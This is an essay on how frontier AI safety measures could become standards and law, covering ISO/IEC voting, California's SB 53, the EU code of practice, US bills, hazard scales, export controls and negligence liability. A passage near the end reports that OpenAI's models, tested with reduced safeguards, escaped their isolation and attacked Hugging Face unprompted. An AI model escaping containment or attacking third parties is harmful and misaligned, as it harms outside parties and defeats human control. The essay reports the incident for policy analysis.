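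ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, work through national delegations. A joint committee drafts a standard and comments on it, and then national standards bodies vote. The process usually takes 18 months to three years. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote and 21 approve, the draft has more than the two-thirds it needs but still fails, because 30% voted against. A fairly small minority can therefore block a draft, which probably makes it harder to agree on specific numbers.

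The main formal standard for AI so far is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation manages the technology. Auditors can certify a company against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling risk, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous any one of its models is.

None of these documents is binding by itself. But a 1995 law requires US agencies to use standards from voluntary bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own. A US regulator that needed a test for frontier models would therefore have to look first at what those bodies had published.

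### Holding companies to their own frameworks

California passed SB 53 before there was an agreed standard. Since January 2026, the law has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state can now enforce a threshold that a company chooses for itself, but only against that company.

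SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. Developers will therefore have to explain how they use NIST's framework once it is final, even if the law does not change.

The weakness is that each company decides how much to promise. Suppose developer A promises in its framework not to release a model that takes over a named test network in more than three of ten runs, unless certain safeguards are in place, while developer B promises only "appropriate measures" for "highly capable" models. If both release the same dangerous model without those safeguards, the attorney general has a clear case against A but a poor one against B. A's lawyers might well advise it to make next year's framework as vague as B's.

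In their November 2026 guide to carrying out the law, Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, along with which companies to cover and how officials should sort incident reports. In this approach, which they call "trust but verify", companies design their own practices, since they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence for government bodies to check. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, to OpenAI and to the state office that receives incident reports, so the study draws on people who know the subject well but aren't entirely detached from it.

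New York and Illinois have followed California's example. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. If that pattern continues, companies' voluntary frameworks will partly determine what later laws require.

### Europe's code of practice

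In the European Union, a standard can change a company's legal position without being compulsory. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard in support of a law, then lists the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised standard" gets a "presumption of conformity": regulators assume it meets the matching parts of the law unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method is good enough.

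In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, due by April 2025, and the committees missed the deadline. The request covered high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not general-purpose models.

For those, the Act provides a code of practice as a stopgap. Independent experts wrote it in about ten months, with comments from roughly 1,000 participants, and finished in July 2025. Under the Act, only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, though people often say the code does too. Until such a standard exists, a developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

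Under the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce these duties from August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give the evaluators access. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

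CAISI and UK AISI can't demand access or order a recall. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists both missing powers among ten gaps in Britain's approach. But legal powers don't provide expertise. The EU can insist on access but has a much shorter record of testing frontier models than Britain, whose experienced testers depend on developers' consent.

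### The proposals in Congress

Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI proposals by early December 2026. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, followed a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and his Democratic partner was Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

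According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version of the bill would make every frontier developer publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it released the model. The Commerce Department would license private organisations to verify the largest developers' work. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days in the earlier draft. They would have to report three of the four kinds of incident even if no one had been harmed. Congress's auditor would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the companies they checked.

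The maximum penalties in these laws and bills differ enormously. Suppose a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year ignores one reporting duty for 90 days, and the authorities count this as a single violation. The maximum penalty would be $1 million under SB 53, or about 13 minutes of the developer's revenue. It would be $90 million under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, and $1.2 billion under the EU's AI Act.

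Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger proposals appeared at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican in the House. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

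Companies have made proposals too. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* in June 2026. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The Next Web reported some of the bill's terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

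| Proposal | Who sets the measure and who verifies | What a failed test could lead to | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards in the revised version; licensed private verifiers for the largest developers in the July version | The government can block the model | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No approval, so no release | Stay in force |
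| SAFE AI Act draft | New regulator, with government evaluators inside the companies | The government can block the model | Stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | The government can block the model if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Some lose force, though Anthropic says it will rewrite that wording |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI sets methods and tests the most capable models; private auditors check the company each year | CAISI recommends fixes, but the developer decides whether to release | Lose force where they cover the same risks |

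These differences matter most when a result is uncertain. Suppose a model fails to break into a test network in all ten runs, which is too few to show that it can't. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval until someone ran more tests. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could go on sale unless the government persuaded a judge that catastrophe was imminent, and ten failed runs would be very unlikely to persuade one. Hashim thinks the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft would, however, have given Anthropic the court hearing it didn't get in June, when a letter was enough to take Fable 5 offline.

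Four months earlier, in June, Anthropic had proposed something tougher. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the proposal as a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed.

Most of Khan's article is a close reading of OpenAI's blueprint, which would require CAISI to test the most capable models before release but let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would then be limited by CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could test one model a month and developers finished three, two would be released untested without anyone breaking the law. Khan also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might get faster and more independent assessments by doing them itself than by building up a market of private assessors.

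Microsoft now wants mandatory testing as well. In December, its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposed that governments test the most advanced models before release and build on standards already emerging in industry, but keep authority over the requirements. It also called for a discussion about whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities outright. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all now accept some role for government in testing, but they disagree about what should happen after a bad result.

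### A hazard scale borrowed from nuclear safety

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a common set of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to check that the safeguards matched the level.

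The document has no named author, so it isn't clear who would take responsibility for it in Congress. The proposal is simple and fairly attractive because it connects a shared measure of danger to a compulsory response, which many current policies don't do.

It has two models, which work differently. Engineers assign a nuclear facility to a hazard category by dividing the amount of each radioactive material on site by that material's listed threshold quantity, then adding up the fractions. A site falls in the category if the total is at least 1, so a site with 60% of the threshold for one material and 50% for another qualifies with a total of 1.1. The method works because a gram of plutonium is equally radioactive everywhere, and physicists know roughly what dose it could deliver.

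AI has no unit of measurement comparable to the gram. A model's measured ability changes with the tools, prompts and budget that testers give it, so examiners couldn't assess it just by adding up a list of ingredients.

Biosafety levels are a closer match. Each of the four levels specifies laboratory practices, equipment and building design. Experts assign a pathogen to a level by judging how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Anthropic borrowed this approach for its first safety policy in 2023. Two US health agencies first published the biosafety manual in 1984. It is still officially advice, but under federal rules on the most dangerous pathogens, laboratories should consider it when they write their safety plans. This gives the manual legal weight, and the agencies can still revise it freely.

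Six months is very little time to do this for AI. UK AISI took almost that long just to build its Zero Energy network. The agencies could probably publish sensible descriptions of the levels by the deadline, but they would struggle to agree on tests that reliably show which level a model belongs in.

### Purchasing and export controls

A government can also require a measurement from companies that sell to it, without passing a new law. Federal agencies already do this for AI, though for political bias rather than danger. According to MeriTalk, in December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget gave agencies until early March 2026 to make sure their AI was "truthful". Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed writing similar purchasing conditions into law, along with annual outside audits for political discrimination.

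OpenAI would have the government use the same power for safety, by banning agencies from using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation. The ban could take effect quickly and would cover systems as people use them, with their safeguards on. It would also suit OpenAI, which already has a testing agreement with CAISI, better than a rival without one. Its main limit is that a developer with few government customers could ignore it. The payment card industry made CVSS scores matter because no online shop could easily do without cards, but AI companies depend far less on the federal government.

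Export controls are harder to ignore. The Commerce Department can issue them without the public consultation that most federal rules require, so a measurement can become law quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration did this with training computation, requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

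In June 2026 the department used the same powers against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without relying on any published measurement. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government needs an option between those two extremes. Severity levels with a set response for each could provide one if officials agreed to be bound by them. Until they do, export controls give the government a lot of power over companies but do little to turn any particular measurement into a lasting standard.

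### What a careful company would have done

Voluntary frameworks can also become legal standards through the courts, even if no legislature ever mentions them. A person who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and judges often look at industry practice to decide what reasonable care was. If most developers follow a framework, a judge may therefore use it to decide whether a developer was negligent.

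Following industry practice doesn't guarantee that a company will win. In 1928 a storm sank two barges off New Jersey while the tugs towing them had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owners liable in 1932, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

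B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose 59 extra test runs cost a developer $10,000 and have a one in 1,000 chance of preventing $100 million of damage. P × L is then $100,000, ten times the cost, so skipping the runs looks careless. Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for a frontier model, but a shared severity scale would at least give both sides a common way to argue about L.

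A pending lawsuit may test this. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes running the models with reduced safeguards to test their full cyber abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to target it.

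California could use this account to argue that anyone who switches off a model's safeguards needs much stronger barriers around the test. OpenAI could argue from the same account that it followed the practice of the time, and that its proposal for higher industry standards shows that no adequate ones existed. If the case depends on reasonable care, the court will need some idea of what a careful developer did in July 2026. It would probably look at companies' own frameworks and at guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Forum. But the parties may settle first, as happens in most civil cases, which would leave no ruling for other developers to follow.

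Congress may make such suits easier, or give the question to a regulator. In October a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The draft, called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in September senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. An official could then apply the standard before anyone was hurt, which a court normally can't do.

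Liability works badly for the largest risks. A company can't pay for damage worth many times its own value, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. For smaller incidents, liability has the advantage that courts can expect more of developers as better precautions become common or cheap, without waiting for anyone to amend a rule.

### When to legislate

Supporters of early legislation point to incidents that voluntary arrangements failed to prevent. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders about that summer's incidents. They argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose, and they asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models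 for developers and might gain work from compulsory audits, but the incidents aren't in dispute. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) adds that the United States has long checked products that affect public health and safety before sale.

Law is also slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, according to Hashim and colleagues. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. A legislature that waits for settled science before acting would add to that delay.

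The argument for waiting is that little is ready to be written into standards or law. Khan notes that loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI) have no agreed measure, although OpenAI's blueprint depends on both. Easier definitions can also take years. A 2022 law required critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later they still had no settled definition of which incidents counted. Singer and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too soon may entrench an ineffective policy while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

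American workplace safety shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of turning voluntary standards into law early. In 1970 Congress gave the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration two years to turn existing voluntary standards into binding rules without the usual public consultation. Workers had enforceable protections within months, much sooner than if the agency had waited. But much of the text had never been meant as law, and in 1978 the agency revoked 928 provisions as unnecessary. Others stayed for decades, and some fell badly out of date. The agency's rule on flammable liquids derives from the 1969 edition of a fire code whose publisher has revised it many times since.

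An early federal law could also remove a better state law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework helps only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws, which is costly and confusing for companies. Khan warns that if Congress cancels SB 53 now and CAISI needs years to develop its methods, companies would face neither law in the meantime. Hashim worries that a weak bill would use up the current political interest and make a stronger one less likely. Congress could address Khan's objection by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests were running. That wouldn't satisfy Londono immediately, but companies would know that the patchwork was going to end.

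Both OpenAI and some of its critics favour starting now and revising later. OpenAI wants governments to agree on safeguards today and strengthen them as capabilities grow. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes binding federal standards that the government would revise periodically, drawing on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts. Government examiners would check compliance at first, and private verifiers would help only once their market was robust enough to resist capture by the companies they checked.

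A well-tested way to give a voluntary standard legal force is to pass a statute that refers to it, while another organization maintains the standard. The wording of the reference affects whether later versions are covered. When a federal regulation cites an outside standard, it normally covers only the edition that the agency named, so the agency needs a new rule to adopt the next one. Some state laws cover new versions automatically. Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they follow the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or another listed standard, and gives them a year to comply when the standard changes. Texas' AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a limited defence that refers to the most recent version of a NIST guide on generative AI.

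If a law's reference to a standard updates automatically, the law stays current, but whoever revises the standard can change people's legal position without a vote. This is a serious problem if an industry body maintains the standard, and a milder one if an agency like NIST does. Khan points out that binding federal requirements normally need public notice, comments and a stated reason for each change, which protects against capture and lets companies plan ahead. But that procedure would be far too slow for replacing tests that can stop being useful within months.

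Congress could put some parts of a framework in statute and leave others to an agency. The statute could name and fund the custodian, require tests before release and specify who can stop a model. The agency could set thresholds by public rulemaking, perhaps once a year, and its technical staff could replace tests that were no longer useful. The statute should also require that results be published, so that no administration can end publication with an instruction, as happened at CAISI.
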